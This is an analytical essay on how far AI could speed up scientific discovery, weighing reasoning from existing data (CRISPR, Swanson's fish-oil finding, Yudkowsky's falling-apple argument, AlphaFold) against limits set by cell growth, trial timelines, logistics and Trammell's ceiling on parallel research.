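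A smarter biologist might have guessed better, but probably could not have been certain, because both wrong guesses are true of some other bacteria. By Lander's classification, some have CRISPR systems that attack RNA, and others have systems that need only one guide. Which system a given microbe uses is an accident of its evolution, so someone had to examine the microbe to find out.

This makes CRISPR a weaker example than Amodei suggests. He writes that people had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realize they could use it for editing. But in 1987 they knew only about the repeats. Nobody had good evidence that the repeats were part of an immune system until 2003, or proof until 2007, so people could have overlooked the idea of repurposing it for five to nine years, not 25.

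Those later years do support Amodei in another way. Bacteria grow overnight and a test-tube reaction takes hours, so very little of the time between 2003 and 2012 was unavoidable waiting. Perhaps four results had to come one after another, and a well-equipped general agent that saw why CRISPR mattered in 2003 might plausibly have got through them in a year. The field lacked people. Mojica had hardly any laboratory space or money, and a Dutch group paid for its CRISPR work out of a grant for something else. This fits Amodei's remark about small, improvised projects. His claim about the same few people fits less well, since Lander credits a dozen or so scientists and maps the work across twelve cities in nine countries. More and better researchers would have brought CRISPR forward by years, mostly by running the experiments sooner.

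### A discovery made in the library

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made a discovery without a laboratory. He had been reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels clamp shut in the cold and fingers turn white and painful. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, clumped too easily. Papers on fish oil reported that eating it made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to constrict. Swanson noticed that the two sets of papers hardly ever cited each other. He combined their findings in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* and proposed that fish oil might help patients with the syndrome.

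If one literature shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C, even if nobody has written about A and C together. Swanson used this method again in 1988 to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine. An AI that has read everything should be very good at finding such links, which people missed because nobody reads both literatures.

Swanson's proposal was still only a hypothesis. In 1989 doctors in Albany, New York, published a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. The papers that gave Swanson the idea didn't include this exception, which doctors need to know when deciding which patients should take the oil.

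It is also unclear when such connections would run out. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues, who let an AI system extend a web of scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the web farther from its starting point, though the system kept finding new links between distant parts of it. Such links can be valuable, as Swanson's was. But 10,000 concepts make about 50 million pairs, most of them worthless, and somebody has to pick the few worth testing.

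Some of the old evidence also isn't usable as it stands. Medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has said that his field has "piles and piles of data" that nobody knows how to clean up, according to Transformer. Some of it is in paper notebooks and on floppy disks. An AI can transcribe a notebook, but it can't recover a sample's temperature if nobody wrote it down.

### How much one observation can settle

The boldest case for relying on reasoning rather than more data is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. The flickering stops after a month and a half. The message is about half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo, and encodes a single picture from another universe with different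 physics. The next picture comes ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out much of how objects move in the other universe, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted. Eventually humanity outwits the senders, who think so slowly that half a billion human years pass in three of their days.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. Three frames are enough to show an acceleration, and Einstein began developing his theory from the fact that everything falls with the same acceleration.

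Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what data can reveal. On average, one yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty perfect observations could therefore pick out one hypothesis among about a million (2²⁰), and half a megabyte of data could in theory distinguish vastly more hypotheses than anyone could write down. He argues that this limit is far above anything human scientists have reached. He also grants that a bit of data doesn't help answer a question it isn't correlated with.

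*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, argues that a video of the fall contains too little evidence to establish either Newton's theory of gravity or Einstein's. Newton's theory says that two apples attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than its neighbour pulls. The video would also look the same if the ground exerted a constant force, or if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. The difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is much smaller still. Astronomers saw it in Mercury's orbit, which drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The article's own pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made by software with neither theory in its code.

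One reader replied that the observations fit both theories equally well, and that Einstein's equations may be as simple as Newton's to a good enough mathematician. This is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky wrote, since he claimed only that relativity would be on the list of candidate theories. But correcting a satellite's clock requires knowing which theory is right. Yudkowsky unintentionally illustrates the difference in his own story, where two rival theories survive ten years of work on the first picture, and the first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of flickering, are enough to rule out one of them.

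### Einstein and the eclipse

A later version of the argument starts from real data. It appears in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a question-and-answer page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page points out that astronomers first tested relativity on new data in 1919, when they photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found that the sun's gravity had bent the starlight. Physicists could make progress before then because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit.

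Scientists tend to discount evidence that predates a theory, because it is easy to build a theory to fit known facts. According to the supplement, this rule is a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating, and better reasoners should be able to manage without it. They could also act before a test shows which theory is right. By the supplement's account, engineers put two clocks on the first GPS satellites, one corrected for relativity and one not, so the system would work either way.

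The eclipse test came three and a half years after Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915, not eight years as the supplement says. Eight years is the gap from 1911, when he published a prediction that was half the correct size. That error strengthens the argument, because he corrected it by working out the rest of the theory before anyone had photographed the effect.

Mercury's orbit is probably the best example of a problem that could be solved with old data. Urbain Le Verrier reported an unexplained drift in the orbit in 1859. Astronomers had been timing Mercury's passages across the sun since the 17th century, so the drift could be measured accurately. Einstein explained it 56 years later. Better thinking might have saved decades of that time, but not all of it, because Einstein also needed what physicists had learned in between about light and electricity.

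### What thinking cannot supply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the opposite view in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without further work in the world. Kelly was answering a prediction that a superhuman AI would solve protein folding within hours, order proteins by email and have working nanotechnology in days. He argued that no intelligence could find out how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. He added that even simulations must be tested against real cells, which run at their own speed.

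Reasoning from existing evidence can produce discoveries, as Swanson's work on fish oil and the explanation of Mercury's orbit show, so "nothing new" goes too far. DeBardeleben's narrower claim, that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, is harder to dispute. It allows for such discoveries, and he accepts that machine reasoning may eventually extract far more from the available evidence than it does today.

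A missing measurement matters less when more of the answer follows from something simple. General relativity fits on one line, and a physicist who has that line can predict thousands of observations nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky's argument works for questions like that, provided somebody has already measured the decisive effect accurately. But nobody can deduce from a short equation whether a bacterium's defences attack DNA or RNA, or whether a new drug will damage the liver of one patient in 5,000. Biology has general principles, but much of what matters for medicine is this kind of detail, and here Kelly is mostly right. Some quantities fall in between. Nobody can deduce them, but they follow a pattern across many past measurements, and an AI can learn the pattern and fill in the gaps.

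### Prediction in place of measurement

A simulation calculates what will happen from known rules, as a weather forecast does from the equations of the atmosphere. A statistical prediction uses patterns in past measurements and doesn't need the rules. Either can replace an experiment if it is accurate enough, and a less accurate one can still help researchers decide which experiment to run first. Both require measurements to fit the model and to check where it works.

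*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) sets out the economics of choosing what to test first. If each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2ᴺ possible designs, which is eight for three ingredients and about a billion for 30. A model estimates each design's probability of success. The researcher tests the most promising designs first and stops after a success, or when the next design's probability of success times the value of a success is less than the cost of the test.

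Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works. Finding it by testing them one at a time in random order takes about 500 tests on average. A model that places it anywhere in its top 20 cuts this to about ten. If each test takes four days, the search shrinks from more than five years to about six weeks. But a laboratory that could test all 1,000 at once would need only four days without the model, so the model would save it money but not time. Agrawal and colleagues add that much of the gain may never arrive unless laboratories can test more, because better predictions produce more candidates worth testing.

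AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known example of prediction replacing measurement outright. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can stick to. To find that shape experimentally, researchers must purify the protein and then often crystallise it for X-rays or freeze it for an electron microscope. Transformer estimates that preparing even a handful of proteins this way can take a doctoral student most of a decade.

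DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that structural biologists had been filling since 1971. It also used large databases of protein sequences without known structures. Comparing the sequences of related proteins gives clues to their shape, because two amino acids that touch tend to change together as proteins evolve. In a 2020 competition on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom.

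In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every human protein. According to DeepMind's paper, experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58%. Many of the rest belong to floppy regions that may have no fixed shape. For a protein with a confident prediction, a biologist can often start from the computed shape, which takes minutes, and save experiments for the details that matter.

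Twelve years after Kelly mocked the scenario, a computer program, AlphaFold, did solve its first step, protein folding. It could do so because people had already spent half a century on the experiments. Decades of attempts to calculate protein shapes from physics had done much worse. Amodei takes AlphaFold's success as proof that AI can beat carefully designed human models, and he is right, at least where an archive like the Protein Data Bank exists.

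Knowing a protein's shape is also far from having a cure. The original AlphaFold predicted a mostly static structure, not when a cell makes the protein, what happens if a drug blocks it, or whether the patient benefits. Transformer gives the example of metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body. A perfect structure for every protein would hardly explain why metastasis begins. In the yeast laboratory, AlphaFold could give the shape of each candidate sodium pump, but the biologist would still have to grow the cells to see whether a pump keeps them alive in salty broth.

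### Predicting how a cell will respond

Several groups are now trying to predict that next step. They switch genes on or off in cells, or add drugs, and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. They then train a model on the results and use it to predict the effects of changes nobody has tried. If these "virtual cells" were reliable, the biologist could try her three changes on a computer and grow only the best combination, which might reduce three rounds to one.

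*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models against very simple methods. Five were foundation models, already trained on large collections of cell data. One test used data from an experiment in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human cells. The models were given the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

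The simple method used for comparison adds the two single effects. If turning up one gene raises the activity of a third by two units, and turning up another raises it by one, the method predicts a rise of three. None of the seven models beat it. They also rarely identified the pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum. The yeast biologist most needs to know about these pairs, because they are why she can't choose all three changes at the start. For genes whose changes were not in the training data, none of the models consistently predicted the effect better than the average of all the effects in that data.

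Other researchers think the test is partly at fault. Changing a single gene usually has little effect on most other genes, so a model can score well by predicting the average response every time. That prediction is useless for choosing an experiment because it is the same for every gene. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint from October 2025, argues that the advantage of the simple baselines largely disappears with better measures. Even if that is right, a model that is supposed to replace laboratory work needs to do more than beat an average.

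More data seems to help, at least with an easier task. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released State, a model trained partly on more than 100 million cells that scientists had altered or treated with drugs. Arc reported that State beat simple baselines at predicting the effect of a change in one type of cell when the change had already been tested in others. Biologists could use such predictions to avoid repeating experiments across cell types, but predicting the effect of a change untested in any cell is harder.

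By August 2026 a growing number of biotechnology companies were running laboratory experiments mainly to produce training data, according to the publication Transformer. Investor Jory Bell told Transformer that he now tends to back companies that have found a new way to create a dataset where none exists. Robots can run some of these experiments on hundreds of tissue samples at once. But training a model of how tumours change over three years requires records that cover three years of change.

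## Waiting times set by organisms and materials

Waits in research have four main causes. Cells, animals and chemical reactions need time to produce what the researcher wants to study. Some outcomes, such as death from old age, come long after the treatment meant to change them. Infections, fractures and other events may be so rare that collecting enough of them takes years. Much of the remaining delay comes from queues, shipping and set-up, which have nothing to do with biology or physics. A remedy for one cause often does nothing for another. For example, paying more would shorten a three-week wait for a parcel to clear customs, but not a three-year wait for a tumour to change.

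### Growth and reactions

The doubling times in this table come from Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* and apply to cells in good conditions. The other figures are typical textbook values.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles | 9.4 minutes |
| The gut bacterium *E. coli* doubles | 20 minutes |
| HeLa cells, a fast-growing line of human cancer cells, double | 17 hours |
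| The tuberculosis bacterium doubles | 24 hours |
| A mouse pregnancy | about 3 weeks |
| Concrete reaches the strength engineers design for | 28 days |
| A newborn mouse grows old enough to breed | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Spring wheat grows from seed to seed in a glasshouse | 4 to 6 months |

An experiment usually needs many doublings or several generations, so these times multiply. A single bacterium has to double about 23 times to form a colony of eight million cells, roughly the smallest the naked eye can see. At full speed, that would take *E. coli* just under eight hours and the tuberculosis bacterium 23 days.

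Mice are slower still. Suppose a researcher has one line of mice with an altered gene A and another with an altered gene B, and wants mice with two altered copies of each. She crosses the lines, then breeds the offspring with each other once they mature. Only about one pup in 16 has the right combination, and it also has to mature. The two generations take about 20 weeks. In 2013 Rudolf Jaenisch's group at the Whitehead Institute avoided much of this wait by using CRISPR to alter several genes at once in fertilised mouse eggs. The pups still spend three weeks in the womb, but the researcher can skip a generation of breeding.

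Better conditions can shorten growth itself. In 2018 British and Australian plant scientists reported that they could grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year, instead of two or three, by lighting the plants for 22 hours a day. Some reactions can be shortened even more. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials laboratory that cut the time for sintering, in which heat fuses a powder into a solid, from between two and six hours to ten minutes.

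Bacteria have less room for improvement. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, themselves contain about 7,500 amino acids of protein. An *E. coli* ribosome adds about 15 amino acids a second, so it needs roughly eight minutes to build the protein for one more ribosome. The cell could not double faster than that even if its ribosomes made nothing else, and doubling takes longer in practice because they must also make the cell's other proteins.

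Attempts to speed up cells have so far had small or disappointing results. Korean researchers gave a slow strain of *E. coli* two extra starting points for copying its DNA, which cut its doubling time from 60 minutes to 56. A Californian team stripped another bacterium down to its essential genes, leaving it less DNA to copy, but the latest version takes twice as long to double as its predecessors. A superhuman biologist might do better, but by the ribosome calculation, cells that build protein at *E. coli*'s rate could be sped up by about two and a half times at most.

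### Three days to copy a piece of DNA

Nearly every experiment in molecular biology includes cloning, in which researchers paste a gene into a small loop of DNA, put the loop into bacteria and let the bacteria copy it as they multiply. According to Asimov Press, one round takes at least three days. Colonies of *E. coli* need at least 14 hours to appear on a plate, and a chosen colony then grows in liquid for another 24 hours before researchers can extract the DNA.

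Growth therefore takes about 38 of the 72 hours. The other 34 are spent cutting and pasting DNA, getting it into the cells, purifying it afterwards, and waiting overnight when nobody is in the laboratory. Robots that could do the lab work instantly at any hour would cut the round to about 38 hours, making it less than twice as fast.

To go much faster, the laboratory has to use a different bacterium. *V. natriegens* forms colonies in as little as six hours. If the time in liquid culture shortened in proportion to the doubling time, growth would take about 17 hours in all, and the same perfect robots could finish a round more than four times as fast as now. Even without robots, switching from *E. coli* can save an overnight wait. AZoLifeSciences' *New Microbe Offers Economical Solution for Synthetic Biological Experiments* (2024) reports that when Cornell University researchers put DNA into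 *V. natriegens* at 9 a.m., they had visible colonies by 5 p.m.

Biologists have known about *V. natriegens* for more than 60 years. *Outpacing E. coli*, a preprint from February 2026, says that laboratories still mostly clone in descendants of the *E. coli* strains adopted for convenience in the 1970s. The preprint promotes a trademarked strain of *V. natriegens*, so its case for switching is partly marketing. But if its history is right, habit is part of the reason molecular biologists have spent half a century waiting overnight for *E. coli* to grow. That would fit Amodei's view that many advances could have come earlier.

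Some jobs need no living cells. Researchers can break bacteria open, keep the ribosomes and other protein-making parts, and add DNA to the mixture. Boettner writes in *Expanding the scope of cell-free protein expression* that these cell-free systems make proteins in a fraction of the time it takes to grow a culture. An extract of *V. natriegens* has produced a fluorescent protein in three hours. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, his reply to Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty estimates that faster-growing *E. coli*, or a way to clone genes without an organism, would shorten an experiment by a day or two.

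These substitutions work in cloning because the bacterium is used only to copy DNA, but they fail when the organism itself is being studied. Testing an antibiotic only on a salt-marsh bacterium can't show whether it stops tuberculosis, and a biologist who wants salt-tolerant yeast has to grow yeast.

Mistakes make all of these waits longer. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his London laboratory. After six months, his team discovered that a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Better reasoning could have saved much of that time without making the cells grow faster, but a person or robot would first have had to notice the oily residue floating in the dish.

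### Outcomes that come late

In 2003 the US National Institute on Aging set up the Interventions Testing Program to look for drugs that lengthen the lives of mice. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas test each compound at the same time, under the same protocol, and follow the mice throughout their lives. The Jackson Laboratory's *What makes us live longer… and how do we know?* (2026) reports more than 15 successful compounds so far. The best known is rapamycin, a drug for transplant patients, which works even when treatment starts late in a mouse's life.

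In *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development*, Zhavoronkov, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate from the programme's records that untreated male mice live for an average of 766 days and untreated females for 875. They allow up to 36 months for a study that follows every mouse to its death. Because the programme starts new groups of mice while earlier ones are still ageing, it has tested 62 drugs, according to *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*. But if each study had to build on the results of the last, only about seven three-year studies would fit into the programme's 23 years.

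Companies mostly avoid testing a drug over a mouse's full lifespan before testing it in people. Zhavoronkov and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, know of no biotechnology firm that has done so, even for a drug that patients will take for life. But regulators usually want a two-year cancer study in rats for a drug that people will take for six months or more. Two years is most of a rat's life, and tumours from a weak carcinogen tend to appear late in it. Using more rats would let researchers detect rarer tumours, but it wouldn't make any tumour appear sooner.

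Tests on metals can take longer than tests on animals. Steel under a steady load at high temperature slowly stretches, a process engineers call creep, and eventually breaks. Designers of power stations want to know what load a steel can carry for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science began a creep test on carbon steel in 1969 and was still running it more than 40 years later. An AI could design a better alloy in an afternoon, but engineers would have to wait to learn how it behaves in its twelfth year, unless a shorter test or a calculation could predict this reliably.

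### Waiting for enough events

Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections before statisticians can tell whether the vaccine works, and 0.5% of the volunteers catch the disease each month. With 3,000 volunteers, about 15 catch it each month, so the trial takes ten months. With 30,000, it takes one month. But a treatment meant to prevent a disease that appears after five years takes five years to test, however many people join.

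Many trials involve some of each kind of waiting. A rough formula for their length is:

Time = delay before the outcome can appear + events needed ÷ (participants × event rate)

With no delay, ten times as many volunteers cut the vaccine trial from ten months to one. If the disease took five years to appear and then occurred at the same rate, the same increase would cut the trial from 70 months to 61. Money can shorten the time needed to collect enough cases, as long as enough people volunteer, but it can't shorten the delay before the disease appears.

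The COVID vaccine trials had almost no delay and a very high event rate. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and recorded 170 cases in under four months. Drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, are much harder to test because even people at high risk seldom break a bone. Teslo writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that trials of new osteoporosis drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Following 12,000 people for four years yields 48,000 person-years of observation. Collecting as many in one year would require 48,000 patients, and the drug would need part of that year to strengthen their bones.

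Teslo uses osteoporosis to test the idea that better predictions will make trials faster. Researchers can already predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work by testing them in rats whose ovaries have been removed. About 84% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. The trials are still enormous, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Her case against the idea is convincing for drugs like today's, which make a rare event somewhat rarer, but Amodei's argument relies on much stronger drugs.

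### What a large effect buys

Amodei's argument that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work has solid mathematics behind it. A standard formula for a trial with two equal groups gives the number of events needed as

31 ÷ (ln R)²

where R is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A drug that cuts the risk by a fifth needs about 630 events, while one that halves it needs only 65. With 3,000 people and a risk of 0.5% a month without treatment, the weaker drug needs more than four years of follow-up and the stronger one about six months.

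When patients are already ill and doctors can measure the illness directly, trials can show even faster that a strong drug works. The cystic fibrosis drug Trikafta improved lung function by about 14 percentage points within four weeks in a trial of roughly 400 people. American regulators approved it in 2019, about three months after its maker applied. One reader of Asimov Press argued that if an AI-designed drug for a chronic disease left every patient perfectly healthy by every available measure within months, nobody would need 15 years of trials to see that it worked.

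A large effect reduces the number of events needed, but not the delay before the outcome can appear. Zhavoronkov and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% increase in male mouse lifespan takes 159 mice per group, while detecting a 20% increase takes 41. The smaller study is cheaper, but if it runs until every mouse has died, it lasts longer because the treated mice live longer. The researchers could stop early if most of the untreated mice had died and most of the treated mice were still alive, but they would still have to wait for the untreated mice to begin dying.

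Trials of preventive drugs also have to wait for the disease to develop. If healthy 60-year-olds took a perfect drug for preventing Alzheimer's, it would look like a useless one until untreated participants began to lose their memories. Researchers could shorten the wait by choosing volunteers who are closer to falling ill, but the drug might come too late for some of them.

Even perfect protection against a fast-spreading infection can take years to demonstrate. McCarty mentions lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that gave 100% protection against HIV in a trial of 5,300 women in South Africa and Uganda. The trial began in 2021 but did not produce its first results until June 2024, because the researchers had to enrol thousands of women and follow half of them for at least a year.

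Side effects can be rare or slow to appear even when a drug's benefit is large and immediate. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 5,000, about 15,000 people have to take it before there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Regulators can approve the drug earlier and keep monitoring its safety, as they often do now, but patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

### Queues, parcels and permits

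A lot of research time goes to logistics and administration rather than to growing organisms or observing patients. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), the biologist Ran Blekhman describes queues for shared instruments, late deliveries of chemicals, and legal negotiations between universities over data and materials. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days.

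Some of these delays persist because customers put up with them. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* (2025), Stephen Malina, who works on machine learning at the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, complains that it can take days to get a price from a contract research company and several emails to locate a sample. He points to firms that already do better. One sequences a cloned loop of DNA overnight for $15, and another guarantees results from its protein tests within three weeks.

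Better organisation can save a lot of time. The researchers behind the six-month protein-engineering project thought that, with the same proteins and chemistry, better planning could have cut it to two months, and running machines continuously could have cut it to one or two weeks.

In 2026 a San Francisco start-up called Capable announced a laboratory that could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. That figure is the company's own claim. Blekhman notes that Capable built its own animal facility, had protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby, and he argues that the speed-up came from the laboratory rather than the AI. That distinction may be too sharp, since a capable AI agent could also work out which permits and people other laboratories need to have ready. A one-day experiment can test whether a drug has reached a mouse's liver, but testing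 whether the drug extends the mouse's life still requires waiting to see how long it lives.

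## Running many experiments at once

A laboratory that can't make its mice age faster can still test more drugs on more mice at the same time. Whether this speeds up the research depends on how many rounds the project needs, because

Total time = number of rounds × time per round

When researchers run experiments in batches, each batch takes as long as its slowest experiment, plus any time spent thinking before the next batch. The capacity to run more experiments at once saves time only by fitting the same experiments into fewer batches, which works only if researchers can plan the experiments in a batch without seeing the results of the others in it.

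### A screen, a threshold and a chain

Suppose the yeast biologist has 96,000 strains and wants to know which grows best in salty broth. This is a screen, in which no result changes what she tests next. With one 96-well plate per round, she needs 1,000 rounds of four days, or almost 11 years. With 1,000 plates, she needs only one round, so the work is a thousand times faster. Using 10,000 plates would be no faster, because there would be no strains left to test on the extra plates.

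A search for a threshold gains much less. Suppose she wants to find where a gene starts on a stretch of DNA a million letters long. She can delete everything to the left of a chosen letter and see whether the gene still works. If it does, the gene starts further right. Testing one deletion at a time, she begins in the middle and halves the remaining stretch in every round. This takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. With 999 deletions at a time, she can divide the stretch into 1,000 segments, see which one contains the start, and then do the same within that segment. This takes two rounds. For N ordered options and k tests per round, the number of rounds is

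log N ÷ log (k + 1)

rounded up to a whole number. For a million options and rounds of four days, this gives:

| Tests per round | Rounds | Days | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 12 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 8 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 4 | 999,999 |

With 999 tests per round, she finishes in a tenth of the time but runs 100 times as many tests. To save another four days, she would have to multiply that number of tests by 500. The table also assumes that no test gives a wrong answer.

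When each experiment needs the result of the last, extra capacity saves no time. The biologist needs three rounds to make three dependent changes to her yeast, whether she has one plate or a thousand.

Some projects are done one step at a time only because testing every combination at once would take too many experiments. A researcher who needs three changes and has 20 candidates for each can test all 8,000 combinations in one round, on 84 plates. But ten changes with 20 candidates each would make about ten trillion combinations. She also has to be able to list the candidates in advance. Emmanuelle Charpentier's group could not have planned experiments on the second CRISPR RNA before discovering it.

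Drug development starts with screens, which test many compounds at once, and ends with trials that run mostly in sequence, because a company usually waits for the results of a small trial before it designs a large one. Drug companies have greatly expanded their screening. Yet *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cost of developing an approved drug, after inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years, and names clinical trials as a major cause. This trend suggests that a shortage of screening wasn't the main thing holding drugs back. It doesn't prove that screening was useless, because new drugs also have to improve on a growing number of existing ones.

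### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks economists have neglected this problem. He sets out his argument in a paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, and in a shorter article from July 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The article starts from a difference between goods and ideas. An economy with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, by doing everything twice. But if two research teams do the same work, they produce one discovery and a copy that is worth almost nothing.

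Standard models of research allow for some of this waste. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a common version for AI research:

Ȧ = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and Ȧ is the speed at which it improves. E is the amount of effective research labour, β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ reflects how strongly progress responds to extra labour. If λ is one half, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Even if λ is very small, enough researchers could in principle produce any speed of progress.

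Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

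Trammell therefore caps effective research labour at a level set by what he calls parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. Effective research labour is the smaller of this cap and the raw supply of researchers and equipment. If a field has a million AI agents but can usefully employ only 10,000, it progresses as if it had 10,000. Trammell's example of such technology is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents, and the 96-well plate serves the same purpose in the yeast laboratory.

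He thinks this ceiling has rarely mattered so far because the world has had too few researchers to reach it. It could matter a great deal once AI can do AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same computers run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Trammell distinguishes three possible outcomes:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the standard models are right.
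2. It improves faster than the technology the researchers are working on, but more slowly than their numbers grow. Progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer to do so.
3. It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Running experiments in parallel can speed up AI research only so far, even though the experiments run on computers. A single training run has serial depth because it involves long sequences of calculations, each of which uses the result of the one before. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes other advances, such as faster chips. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more.

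The researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on the future of chip research, warns that parallel projects may keep rediscovering the same innovations. AI agents have an advantage because they can share code and complete records of experiments without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large but one-time rise in the ceiling when machines take over from people.

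Copies of the same AI also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell imagines that every copy of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, is as clever as Einstein. A hundred Einsteins might still have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. Even if the errors of any two copies have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a million copies' guesses about an experiment is no more accurate than the average of ten independent guesses. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

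Chan and colleagues accept part of Trammell's criticism. They cite his paper and acknowledge that the standard equation may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. But a ceiling could be so high that it makes no difference for years. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology, and says the value of his new parameter has "barely been studied".

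To measure it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. One possible problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as efficiently as possible. He also suggests studying the history of the contest's records. If each improvement works without the others, people could have found them all at once, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them in order.

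In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents based on OpenAI and Anthropic models made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. They cut the number of training steps to 2,930, 2% below the human record of 2,990. The company did not vary the number of agents, so its result can't show at what point adding more agents stops helping. It does show that thousands of runs can produce only a small gain on a problem that people have already worked hard on.

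### How independent the big discoveries are

Amodei accepts that some major discoveries in biology depend on earlier ones, but his forecast relies on his belief that many, perhaps most, do not. He lists some of the discoveries he has in mind, so readers can check how much each one depended on the others.

| Discovery on Amodei's list | What it owed to others on the list |
|---|---|
| The germ theory of disease | Light microscopes made bacteria visible |
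| Optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire with light | Gene sequencing helped identify the light-sensitive protein, which comes from algae |
| CAR-T, which reprogrammes immune cells to attack cancer | Gene sequencing helped researchers join parts of two immune-system genes |
| CRISPR gene editing | Genome sequencing revealed the repeats and the viruses that matched the spacers |
| mRNA vaccines against COVID | Sequencing gave the virus's genetic code, and electron microscopy of related viruses helped designers stabilise its spike protein |

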